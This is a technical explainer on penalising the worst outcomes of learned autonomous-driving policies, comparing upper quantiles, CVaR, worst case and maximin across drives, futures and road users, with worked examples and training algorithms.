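# Tail-risk penalties in learned autonomous driving policies: upper quantiles, conditional value-at-risk and who bears the risk

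## What does a learned driving policy optimise, and what does an average leave out?

A driving policy is the rule that maps what an automated car observes to what it does. In a learned policy, the rule is a neural network whose settings a training algorithm has adjusted over a very large number of practice drives, usually in simulation. Most such training uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which designers define a reward for each moment of a drive. The reward is a number, and the algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total over the drive.

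The training algorithm normally optimises an average over drives, and severe crashes are rare enough to have little effect on it. A tail penalty is a training term or constraint that depends on the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% of drives, and not only on the average. Researchers usually define it using an upper quantile (the cost that at most a stated share of drives exceeds) or conditional value-at-risk, CVaR (the average cost over the worst share). The ego vehicle is the car the policy controls, and its occupants are the people inside it. Vulnerable road users are pedestrians, cyclists and others with no vehicle body around them.

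### One drive and its return

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. At each step, the policy receives the positions and speeds of the 63 closest objects, the closest 200 pieces of road, the car's own size and speed, and the next two waypoints on its route. It then outputs an action that combines one of 13 steering angles with one of seven accelerations between −4 and +4 m/s². The simulator moves the scene forward by a tenth of a second and computes a reward, so a thirty-second drive contains 300 steps.

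With the weights at the values that Sisask and colleagues used for testing, each waypoint earns 0.25. Every step with an acceleration above 3 m/s² loses 0.01, for comfort. Hitting another vehicle loses 1 + 0.1*v*, where *v* is the car's speed in metres per second, and ends the drive. (The full list also has a red-light penalty, a road-edge penalty and some very small terms for lane position, heading and movement, which the sums below leave out.)

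The return is the sum of the rewards over one drive τ of *T* steps:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

Suppose the car passes six waypoints and brakes hard for one second on the way. Its return is 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. Suppose instead that it passes three waypoints and then hits another vehicle at 10 m/s. The return is 0.75 − 2 = −1.25. Traffic varies from drive to drive, so the same policy produces both kinds of drive, and training maximises the expected return:

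$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\,[R(\tau)]$$

Here π is the policy and the expectation is the average over all the drives it would produce. (Most training algorithms also give later rewards slightly less weight than earlier ones, but that doesn't affect the argument here.) A policy that optimises only this average is risk-neutral.

A hundred clean drives average 1.40. If one of them ends in a crash, the average drops to 1.37. An extra 0.3 seconds of hard braking on every drive would lower it by about as much, so at these weights one crash in a hundred drives and a slightly jerkier ride on all of them have nearly the same effect on the average.

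Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this kind of arithmetic into a test. They took published driving rewards and compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine rewards allowed the calculation, and under seven of them the crash scored higher. They then asked what share *p* of successful trips would make driving exactly as good as staying parked:

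$$R(\text{parked})=p\,R(\text{success})+(1-p)\,R(\text{crash})$$

For the two invented drives above, with a parked car earning about zero, *p* is 0.47, so driving scores higher than parking until more than half the trips end in a crash. Under each of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues examined, a car could crash as often as they roughly estimated a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would, and still score at least as well as a parked one.

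A policy trained on such a reward won't necessarily crash half the time, because fewer crashes still earn more reward and a good optimiser will keep reducing them. The indifference point gives the exchange rate between progress and crashes, which decides what happens when the two conflict. Lenient penalties also have a practical purpose, since a beginner policy crashes constantly and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

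The average also depends on which drives go into it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies by having them drive among copies of themselves, with a reward that covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. Their at-fault collision rate was close to zero among these copies, but not in traffic that followed a standard rule-based driver model. Policies trained with a reward that also included comfort and lane-keeping terms failed in the same way.

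### What a collision costs in common rewards

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms of driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. They list a dozen examples of the simplest safety term. It is a fixed negative number for a collision and zero otherwise, so a scrape in a car park gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed.

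*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), a recent and successful design, keeps the flat penalty. It rewards the policy almost entirely for the percentage of the route it completes. A collision ends the drive and subtracts 1 point, the same as running a red light. Most of the real penalty is the reward lost for the unfinished route, so a crash at the halfway mark loses about 50 points and a crash just before the destination about 1. The penalty therefore depends on where along the route the crash happens, not on how hard the impact is.

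Other designs scale the collision penalty with severity. The Tartu penalty doubles between a standstill and 10 m/s. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, multiply the penalty by 0.5 + 0.5*v*/*v*<sub>max</sub>, so a crash at top speed is penalised twice as heavily as one at a crawl. Both penalties rise much more slowly than kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, vary the penalty by victim instead, subtracting 10 from the reward for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, at any speed. The Tartu policy's input doesn't include an object's class, because the perception software on the real car can't tell pedestrians from vehicles, so the network has to infer the class from size and speed.

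Test scores can hide severity as well. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a driving model called DrivoR in simulations reconstructed from real scenes. One had learned from recordings of human drives and the other from a reinforcement-learning teacher in a simplified simulator. Their average driving scores were similar, at 35.7 and 38.5, and both completed about half of their routes. But the version that imitated human drives collided at 5.27 m/s on average and the other at 1.95 m/s, roughly a sevenfold difference in kinetic energy.

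### Harm, and how mass divides it

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) provides a measure of severity that a computer can evaluate during a drive. Its planner generates candidate paths, scores each one with a hand-written formula and follows the best, so it learns no driving policy. Its risk measure works equally well for learned policies, and Li and Okhrin train on it.

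Risk, for a given person, is the probability of a collision times the harm the collision would do to that person. Harm *H* runs from 0 to 1 and rises with Δ*v*, the change of speed that the person's vehicle or body undergoes in the impact:

$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

This is an S-shaped curve. Harm stays near zero for small changes of speed, climbs steeply around *H* = 0.5, where *c*₁Δ*v* equals *c*₀ − *c*<sub>area</sub>, and flattens towards 1. The term *c*<sub>area</sub> depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, with separate curves for people protected by a vehicle and people who are not. They calibrated the scale to the probability of a serious or worse injury, and deliberately left out age and sex.

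The change of speed follows from the conservation of momentum. If two bodies A and B collide and move on together, the change for A is

$$\Delta v_A=\frac{m_B\,u}{m_A+m_B},\qquad\text{with}\quad u^2=v_B^2+v_A^2-2v_Av_B\cos\theta$$

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed before the impact and θ is the angle between the two directions of travel. The closing speed *u* is the speed at which the two approach each other. Each party undergoes a share of it in proportion to the *other* party's mass.

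Take a 1,500 kg car that meets a 90 kg cyclist at a closing speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h). The cyclist's speed changes by 1,500/1,590 × 10, or about 9.4 m/s. The car's changes by 90/1,590 × 10, or about 0.6 m/s, and its occupants feel something like a firm tap on the brakes. The ratio between the two is the ratio of the masses, nearly 17 to 1. Against another 1,500 kg car at the same closing speed, each side would undergo 5 m/s. Against a 15-tonne lorry the car would take 9.1 of the 10, which puts its occupants roughly where the cyclist was, though with a body shell and belts around them. (The formula covers only the first impact. A cyclist who is thrown onto the road may suffer a second.)

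If a car swerves away from a cyclist and hits a lorry instead, nearly all of the change in speed can fall on the car's occupants rather than the cyclist. A flat collision penalty is the same for both crashes.

Risk is also defined as an average, the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. A 1% chance of harm 0.5 and a 50% chance of harm 0.01 both give a risk of 0.005, so a remote chance of serious injury counts the same as a likely bump.

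### A separate cost and a limit on its average

Once there is a number for harm or risk, a designer can subtract it from the reward, which means choosing an exchange rate between risk and progress in advance. Constrained reinforcement learning avoids that choice. It keeps a second signal, the cost *c*<sub>t</sub>, which is zero or positive at each step and adds up over the drive to *C*(τ). The designer sets a limit *d* on the expected cost *J*<sub>C</sub>(π) = 𝔼[*C*(τ)], and training solves

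$$\max_{\pi}\;J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

The cost can be a count of violations, a measure of risk such as the one above, or anything else that is bad when it is high. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most widely used way to enforce the limit is a Lagrange multiplier λ, a price on cost that the algorithm adjusts as it goes:

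$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

Training alternates between updating the policy to improve its return minus λ times its cost, and updating λ. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the rule for λ, which rises in proportion to the overshoot when the average cost is above the limit and falls when the average is below it. If the limit is 25 and the measured average is 40, λ rises and the policy is penalised more heavily for cost. If the average is 19, λ falls and the policy can take somewhat more risk to make progress. With neural networks, this procedure does not guarantee that the final policy respects the limit.

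### Equal averages, unequal drives

λ responds only to the difference between the average cost and the limit. Two invented policies, each driven 100 times with a limit of 25, illustrate this.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the drives | 10 in every drive | 0 in 90 drives, 100 in the other 10 |
| Average cost | 10 | 10 |
| Slack under the limit | 15 | 15 |
| Average cost of the ten worst drives | 10 | 100 |

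Policy B is an example from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026). Both policies satisfy the constraint by the same margin, so λ falls by the same amount for both, even though one drive in ten under policy B has a cost of four times the limit. The average would still be within the limit if 99 drives had zero cost and one had a cost of 2,500. Because the cost of a single drive is itself a sum, a short spell of serious danger can also go unnoticed among many quiet seconds.

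The gap between average and tail cost also appears in trained policies. Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard algorithms on simulated robot navigation, where the robot has to reach goals among hazards. One of them, constrained policy optimization, had an average cost of 19, under the limit of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. That figure comes from three training runs, and the policy had nearly stopped doing its task, with a return of 2.9 where three of the other algorithms reached about 25. Those three had average costs of 47 to 52, so they exceeded the limit even on average. The result is evidence that a policy can have an acceptable average and a bad tail, but it comes from robots and doesn't show how bad the tail would be for a car.

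The obvious remedy is to include the tail in the training objective. Only policies trained this way provide evidence of whether it works. Policies trained under a limit on average cost, like that of Li and Okhrin, and planners that don't use learning, like that of Geisslinger and colleagues, can still show how a change in behaviour shifts risk between the people in the car and the people around it. The remaining questions are whether penalising the tail reduces extreme outcomes, and for whom.

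## How do an upper quantile, CVaR and a worst case differ?

A tail penalty reduces the bad end of a policy's cost distribution to one number. That number can be an upper quantile (which most of the technical literature calls value-at-risk, or VaR), CVaR or the maximum. These measures can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

### The definitions

Let *C* be the cost of one drive and *F*(*z*) the probability that the cost is *z* or less. Choose a level α, such as 0.95. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, define value-at-risk as

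$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(C)=\min\{z : F(z)\ge\alpha\}$$

The upper quantile at α = 0.95 is the smallest cost that at most 5% of drives exceed. The worst case is the highest cost of any drive.

CVaR, the average cost of the worst 1 − α of drives, equals the average of all costs above VaR when costs vary smoothly, and many papers define it that way. But driving costs do not vary smoothly, because most drives have a cost of exactly zero. The boundary of the worst 5% can then fall in the middle of a large group of drives with the same cost. The general definition counts only as much of that group as it takes to fill the tail:

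$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=w\,\text{VaR}_\alpha(C)+(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[C\mid C>\text{VaR}_\alpha(C)],\qquad w=\frac{F(\text{VaR}_\alpha(C))-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The weight *w* is the share of the tail made up of drives whose cost equals VaR. If no drive has a higher cost, CVaR equals VaR.

### Two policies that change places

Here are two new invented policies, with the level at 95%.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
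|---|---|---|
| Cost of the drives | 10 in 2% of drives, otherwise 0 | 3 in 8% of drives, otherwise 0 |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 95% quantile (VaR) | 0 | 3 |
| CVaR of the worst 5% | 4 | 3 |
| Maximum | 10 | 3 |

Under policy A, 98% of drives have zero cost, which is more than 95%, so the 95% quantile is 0. Under policy B, only 92% have zero cost, and the 95% quantile is 3.

The CVaR at the 95% level is the average cost of the worst five drives in a hundred. Policy A's worst five are two drives with a cost of 10 and three with a cost of 0, so its CVaR is 4. The formula gives the same result, with *w* = (0.98 − 0.95)/0.05 = 0.6 and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Policy B has eight drives with a cost of 3, so its worst five all have a cost of 3 and its CVaR is 3.

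A has the lower mean and 95% quantile, but B has the lower CVaR and maximum. A designer who minimises the 95% quantile would therefore choose A, even though its crashes are more severe. If A's bad drives each had a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, its CVaR would rise to 400 but its quantile would still be 0.

For A, two shortcut definitions of CVaR fail to give the average of the worst 5% of costs. Averaging all costs at or above A's quantile gives 0.2, because the quantile is 0 and every drive is included. Averaging only the costs strictly above the quantile gives 10.

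A chance constraint, such as "the probability of coming within two metres of a pedestrian must not exceed 5%", is a limit on a quantile, though engineers often don't call it one. In *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with such a constraint for a planner and replaced it with a CVaR term, because the constraint limits how often the car comes too close but not how close it gets.

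Sarykalin and colleagues point out that estimates of an upper quantile (VaR) are statistically more stable than estimates of CVaR, because they ignore the part of the distribution with the least data. CVaR describes extreme losses adequately only if the model of those losses is right. But extreme losses such as severe crashes are the reason for having a tail penalty, so a measure that is more stable because it ignores them is a poor substitute for CVaR.

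The choice of level matters as much as the choice of measure:

| Share of worst drives | Quantile, A | Quantile, B | CVaR, A | CVaR, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |

Over the worst 10% of drives, A has the lower CVaR, but when the share falls below about 6.7%, the other policy does. CVaR over 100% of drives is the mean, and it approaches the maximum as the share shrinks towards zero. CVaR changes continuously with the share, while A's quantile jumps from 0 to 10 as soon as the level passes 98%.

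Using the maximum removes the need to choose a level, but it can be useless for comparing policies. If harm runs from 0 to 1, and some combination of ice, darkness and another driver's mistake could make any drive fatal, every policy that moves the car has a maximum close to 1. In a simulation, the largest harm observed also tends to grow with the number of drives.

### The Rockafellar and Uryasev formula

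The definition of CVaR is awkward to optimise directly, because it depends on VaR, which changes whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, removed this obstacle for investment portfolios with the formula

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{z}\left\{z+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-z)_+\big]\right\}$$

Here *z* is a trial threshold and can be any number. The expression (*C* − *z*)<sub>+</sub> is the amount by which a drive's cost exceeds the threshold, or zero if the cost is lower. Its expectation is the average excess over all drives, including the many that contribute nothing. Dividing by 1 − α, which for the worst 5% means multiplying by 20, converts this average into the excess per drive in the tail. Adding *z* restores the part of the cost below the threshold.

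Trying several thresholds on the two policies shows how the minimum picks out the right value:

| Threshold *z* | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 20 × 0.20 = 4 | 0 + 20 × 0.24 = 4.8 |
| 1 | 1 + 20 × 0.18 = 4.6 | 1 + 20 × 0.16 = 4.2 |
| 3 | 3 + 20 × 0.14 = 5.8 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

The lowest values are 4 and 3, the two CVaRs, and they occur at thresholds of 0 and 3, the two quantiles. Raising the threshold by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and reduces the second by the same amount times *P*(*C* > *z*)/(1 − α). As long as more than 5% of drives have a cost above *z*, the reduction is larger, so raising the threshold lowers the total. Once fewer than 5% do, raising it further increases the total, so the minimum is at the 95% quantile. The calculation therefore gives VaR as well as CVaR.

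Rockafellar and Uryasev derived the formula for distributions without jumps and dealt with the complications that jumps cause in a follow-up paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. The formula also holds with jumps, as the table shows.

The formula has two practical uses. First, it can estimate CVaR from a sample of drives without an explicit model of the distribution, because the expectation becomes an ordinary average. For 1,000 simulated drives and the worst 5%, the estimate is the threshold plus the summed excesses over it divided by 50, at whichever threshold makes this total smallest. Second, an optimiser can minimise over the decision and the threshold together, which gives the decision with the lowest CVaR. For portfolios, where the loss is a convex function of the amounts invested, this joint problem has no false minima in which an algorithm could get stuck.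 The cost of a drive isn't a convex function of a neural network's settings, so that guarantee doesn't hold for a learned policy, although the formula remains valid.

### Two sign conventions and two ways to state the level

Costs are bad when high, so their bad tail is at the top. Returns and safety margins are bad when low, and their bad tail is at the bottom. The lower-tail CVaR of a return is minus the upper-tail CVaR of its negative, so nothing of substance depends on the choice. In the return convention, however, the Rockafellar and Uryasev formula changes shape. With *s* as the share of worst outcomes and *R* as the return, it becomes

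$$\max_{z}\left\{z-\frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-R)_+\big]\right\}$$

Authors also state the level in two ways, as the share of outcomes in the tail (5%) or the share outside it (95%), and "confidence level" can mean either. *RiSE-Drive* (2026), a method for ranking candidate paths, uses α for the share of outcomes in the lower tail, where the worst ones fall. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) applies CVaR to the return of a learned driving policy. It calls β a confidence level, but β is the share of returns in the lower, worse tail, so a smaller β makes the policy more cautious. Meng and colleagues also use "confidence level" for the tail share.

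The meaning of ε can change even within one research group. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) describes a collision-avoidance controller that works with losses, where ε is the share outside the tail. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats low values as bad, and an ε of 0.05 means the worst 5%. The second paper's formula takes a minimum over the threshold, but this convention needs the maximum. The expression has no minimum, because it falls without limit as the threshold goes to positive or negative infinity.

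Misreading the level can reverse a comparison. If "CVaR at 0.05" refers to the worst 5% of drives, it is 4 for policy A and 3 for policy B. If it refers to the worst 95%, it is 0.21 for A and 0.25 for B. Describing costs and spelling out the share, as in "the worst 5% of drives", avoids both ambiguities.

### Coherence, and adding up the losses of several people

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a sensible measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all four. Applied to driving costs, monotonicity means that if one policy costs at least as much as another in every situation, its risk is at least as high. Translation invariance means that adding a fixed cost to every drive raises the risk by that amount. Positive homogeneity means that doubling every cost doubles the risk. Subadditivity means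 that the risk of a sum is never more than the sum of the separate risks, so combining two investments, for example, cannot create extra risk.

CVaR has all four properties, but VaR lacks subadditivity, according to *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a survey of tail measures for robots. Coherence alone doesn't distinguish CVaR from the expected cost or the worst case, which are also coherent and are the measures roboticists use most often, according to *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017).

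The missing property matters when harm is summed over several people. Suppose a policy causes harm of 1 to one pedestrian in 4% of drives and harm of 1 to another pedestrian in a different 4%. Each person is unharmed in 96% of drives, so each person's 95% quantile is 0. But the total harm is 1 in 8% of drives, so its 95% quantile is 1. With 25 pedestrians, each harmed in a separate 4% of drives, every individual quantile would still be 0 even though the car would injure someone on every drive.

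The quantile also ranks the two-pedestrian cases oddly. If the same 4% of drives harmed both pedestrians, the total harm would be 2 in those drives and 0 in the rest, so its 95% quantile would drop back to 0. Fewer crashes with two victims each would therefore score better than more crashes with one, however severe the harm to each victim.

CVaR avoids this. Each pedestrian's own CVaR is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, and the two add up to 1.6. The CVaR of the total is 1 if the injuries happen in separate drives and 1.6 if they happen together, so it never exceeds the sum. The reason is short. The worst 5% of drives for the total is one particular set of drives. A person's average harm over that set cannot exceed the average over the 5% of drives that are worst for that person, and the same holds for everyone else. A designer who limits each person's CVaR therefore also limits the CVaR of the total. The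 reverse inference fails, because a total can stay the same while the harm moves from one person to another. (A coherent measure can also serve as a guard against wrong probabilities, since it equals the highest average cost over a set of alternative distributions.)

Some older criteria penalise variable costs without singling out a share of worst outcomes. The mean-variance criterion adds a multiple of the variance to the mean. *Optimization of Risk Measures* traces it to Markowitz's work on portfolios and lists two defects: the mean and the variance have different units, and the criterion can conflict with stochastic dominance, the principle that a distribution with consistently lower costs is better. For example, suppose one policy costs 10 on every drive, and a second costs 10 on 90% of drives and nothing on the rest. The second policy never costs more than the first, but its mean plus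 variance is 9 + 9 = 18, against 10 for the first. Replacing the variance with the standard deviation lowers the second policy's score to 12, which still wrongly ranks it behind the first.

An exponential criterion computes (1/θ) ln 𝔼[*e*<sup>θC</sup>], where a larger θ puts more weight on high costs. With θ = 1, policy A scores 6.1 and policy B 0.9. With θ close to zero, the result is close to the mean and A scores better. The criterion is monotone and has no sharp cut-off, but θ is harder to interpret than a share of drives, and its meaning depends on the units of cost.

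### Five per cent of what?

Engineers apply the same formula to moments in time, predicted futures, whole drives and people. Two papers can therefore both report a "CVaR of the worst 5%" even though their methods control quite different risks.

Suppose that one of a hundred drives, each 300 steps long, contains a crash whose cost is spread over ten steps. The worst 5% of steps is 1,500 steps, of which the crash supplies ten. The rest are moderately unpleasant steps, such as those with hard braking or tight gaps. A penalty on the worst steps would therefore mostly target routine discomfort, unless the crash steps cost vastly more than the others. The worst 5% of drives, by contrast, is five drives, one of which contains the crash.

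Meng and colleagues calculate CVaR over predicted futures, separately at each of ten instants along a planned path. A neural network generates ten possible futures for the surrounding traffic over the next five seconds, and an optimiser plans the car's path against all ten. At each instant, the optimiser calculates how far the gap to the relevant vehicle falls short of the safe distance in each future and averages the largest shortfalls. It then adds up the averages from all ten instants. The tolerance is 0.1, so the tail contains only one of the ten futures, and the CVaR at each instant is the largest of the ten shortfalls.

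Sorting the futures separately at each instant also combines events that cannot happen together. Suppose the gap is two metres too small early in one future and two metres too small late in another, with no other shortfalls. Taking the tail at each instant and then summing gives 4, while taking the tail over complete futures gives 2, the largest total in any single future. Meng and colleagues use a single predicted future during training, so the tail term operates only when the car plans.

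The controller of Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed isn't learned, and its uncertainty is about the positions of the car and an obstacle. It pairs sampled positions of the two and takes the tail over those pairs at the next control step. A limit on that tail concerns sensor error over a fraction of a second. That limit doesn't translate directly into a share of drives that end badly, because a drive contains many steps and errors at neighbouring steps are usually related.

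Other systems consider outcomes over a longer horizon. *RiSE-Drive* generates several candidate paths, predicts a distribution of long-term outcomes for each, and averages the lowest quantiles. It combines that average with the mean and a measure of how much the outcome varies across conditions. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* uses neural networks to predict the distribution of return, so the tail of that distribution covers the ways the drive could continue from the present situation.

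*DRIFT* (2026), a system for generating simulated traffic, takes the tail over complete simulated runs. It adds up the risk in each run, including collisions and deadlocks, and penalises only the amount by which the CVaR exceeds a tolerance ε:

$$\Delta^{\text{tail}}=\big[\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R^{\text{tail}})-\varepsilon\big]_+$$

In this formula, *R*<sup>tail</sup> is the accumulated risk of a run. For a driving policy, a tail over whole drives matches most closely what people mean by rare severe crashes. Estimating it takes a lot of computation because each simulated drive yields only one value. It can also differ from the tail the car faces halfway through the same drive.

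### The worst outcomes and the worst-off person

The tail can also be defined across people instead of outcomes. Among 20 road users, the worst-off 5% is one person, and minimising that person's risk is called maximin. This differs from averaging the worst 5% of outcomes.

Three invented manoeuvres around a cyclist illustrate the difference. Manoeuvre P causes the cyclist a harm of 0.1 in 30% of possible futures. Q causes the cyclist a harm of 1 in 2% of futures and the car's only occupant a harm of 1 in another 2%. R causes the cyclist a harm of 1 in 4% of futures and leaves the occupant unharmed. As before, risk is probability times harm.

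| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Occupant's risk | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| CVaR of total harm, worst 5% of futures | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A designer who applies maximin chooses Q, because its worst-off person has a risk of only 0.02. A designer who minimises the CVaR of total harm chooses P, whose worst futures involve a minor injury. Applying maximin to risks of this kind means averaging each person's harm over futures and then comparing people. The CVaR of total harm is calculated by adding up everyone's harm within each future before comparing futures, so it is the same for Q and R, although R puts the whole burden on the cyclist and Q divides it equally between the cyclist and the occupant.

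A designer can also combine the two ideas by calculating each person's CVaR over futures and minimising the highest one. The highest individual CVaR is 0.1 for P, 0.4 for Q and 0.8 for R. P is best under both this rule and the CVaR of total harm, but only this rule ranks Q above R.

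## How is a tail penalty built into training?

A training algorithm needs an estimate of the tail and a way to use it to change the policy. The estimate can come from a second network that predicts the distribution of future cost, or from the costs of finished drives. The algorithm can then use the estimate to choose actions, to adjust the policy directly, or to set the weight on the cost penalty in constrained reinforcement learning.

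### Predicting the distribution of future cost

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts the outcome of the car taking a given action in a given state. A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of outcomes, rather than only the mean as an ordinary critic does. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, an algorithm that represents this distribution by *N* quantiles of equal weight. If *N* is five, these are the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles, and each represents a fifth of the outcomes.

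The critic learns each quantile with a lopsided loss. If δ is the observed cost minus the predicted quantile, and *p* is the quantile's level, the loss is

$$\ell_p(\delta)=\begin{cases}p\,\delta & \text{if }\delta\ge 0\\(1-p)\,|\delta| & \text{if }\delta<0\end{cases}$$

For the 90% quantile, a prediction that is 1 too low has a loss of 0.9 and one that is 1 too high has a loss of 0.1. Each observation above the prediction therefore pushes it up nine times as hard as each observation below pushes it down. The pushes balance when nine observations in ten fall below, which is the definition of the 90% quantile. (The sentence that introduces the loss in the QR-DQN paper swaps the two weights, but the formula after it is right. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) has both in the right order.)

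The critic can learn before a drive ends because its target is the cost of the current step plus its own predicted quantiles for the next state. Training compares each of the *N* predictions with each of the *N* targets. Most versions smooth the loss near δ = 0, which makes training easier but can bias the quantiles.

QR-DQN still chose the action with the best mean. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) went further in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* and chose actions by the tail of the distribution. Their network, IQN, receives the level *p* as an input, so it can output any quantile. To estimate CVaR, the algorithm draws levels only from the bad tail and averages the resulting quantiles. Both papers report tests on Atari video games and use returns, but the procedure is the same for costs.

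Suppose a car is behind a cyclist and can overtake or wait. The cost covers delay as well as harm, and the critic predicts five quantiles for each action:

| | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Mean | Average of the worst 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Wait | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

A risk-neutral policy overtakes, because the average is 3 for overtaking and 4 for waiting. A policy that minimises the average of the worst 40% of outcomes waits, because that average is (2 + 11)/2 = 6.5 for overtaking and (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5 for waiting. Over the worst 80%, the average is 3.75 for overtaking and 4.25 for waiting, so a policy that minimises it would overtake.

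Five quantiles can't describe the worst 5% of outcomes, because the highest estimates the 90% quantile. A crash with a probability of 2% could be missing from all five. With *N* quantiles, the top one is at 1 − 1/(2*N*), so even with 32 quantiles an event rarer than about 1.6% can go unrepresented. IQN draws its quantile levels at random during training instead of using a fixed grid, but few of them fall in the top 1%.

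One training step of the tail-averse version looks like this:

```
given a stored step: state s, action a, cost c, next state s2
for each action b possible in s2:
    tail[b] = average of the worst predicted quantiles for (s2, b)
a2 = the action with the lowest tail
for every pair i, j of quantiles:
    delta = c + gamma * quantile_j(s2, a2) - quantile_i(s, a)
    add the quantile loss of delta at level p_i
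adjust the critic to reduce the total loss
```

Here `gamma`, a number slightly below 1, discounts later costs. The fourth line applies the tail rule again at the next state, which causes a problem when costs accumulate over time.

Steering and acceleration can take continuous values, so an algorithm can't always compare every action. It can instead train a separate policy network, the actor, to output actions whose predicted tail outcomes are good. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* trains its driving policy this way, with a penalty only on the tail of the return and no separate cost signal.

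### Moving the policy away from the worst drives

An algorithm can also do without a critic and use the total costs of complete drives. The Rockafellar and Uryasev formula handles portfolios easily because an investor's choices generally don't affect the market. A driving policy, however, changes which drives happen. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the gradient of CVaR for problems of this kind. On the cost side, for the worst 1 − α of drives, it is

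$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(C-\text{VaR}_\alpha\big)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;\Big|\;C\ge\text{VaR}_\alpha\Big]$$

where θ stands for the policy network's settings. The sum is the direction that would make the actions of that drive more likely. Moving against it, in proportion to the cost above the threshold, makes the worst drives less likely. The simulator's own rules don't depend on θ, so the algorithm needs no formula for the traffic.

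```
repeat:
    simulate N drives and record their total costs
    k = number of drives in the worst share
    q = the k-th highest cost
    g = 0
    for each of the k worst drives:
        g += (cost - q) * sum of gradients of log pi(action | state)
    theta = theta - step_size * g / k
```

Suppose the worst four of 20 drives have costs of 5, 6, 8 and 25. Subtracting the threshold of 5 gives weights of 0, 1, 3 and 20, so the most severe drive dominates the update. Using the full costs as weights would be wrong because the tail must always contain a fifth of all drives. If the policy makes the drive with a cost of 6 rarer, one with a cost of about 5 takes its place, so the tail's total cost falls by about 1, not 6. In an ordinary policy gradient, any constant can be subtracted, but here it has to be the quantile, which is the threshold of 5. Tamar and colleagues give an example in which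 leaving it out makes the error in the gradient arbitrarily large.

The sample quantile is slightly biased, which biases the gradient by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of drives per update. With enough drives per update, and under smoothness conditions that include a continuous distribution of returns, the procedure converges to a local optimum. Tamar and colleagues used it to train a controller for the game Tetris. When the penalty covers a very small share of drives, they recommend importance sampling, which generates bad outcomes more often than they would naturally occur and reduces their weight to compensate. Without importance sampling, a penalty on the worst 5% of simulated drives discards the other 95%.

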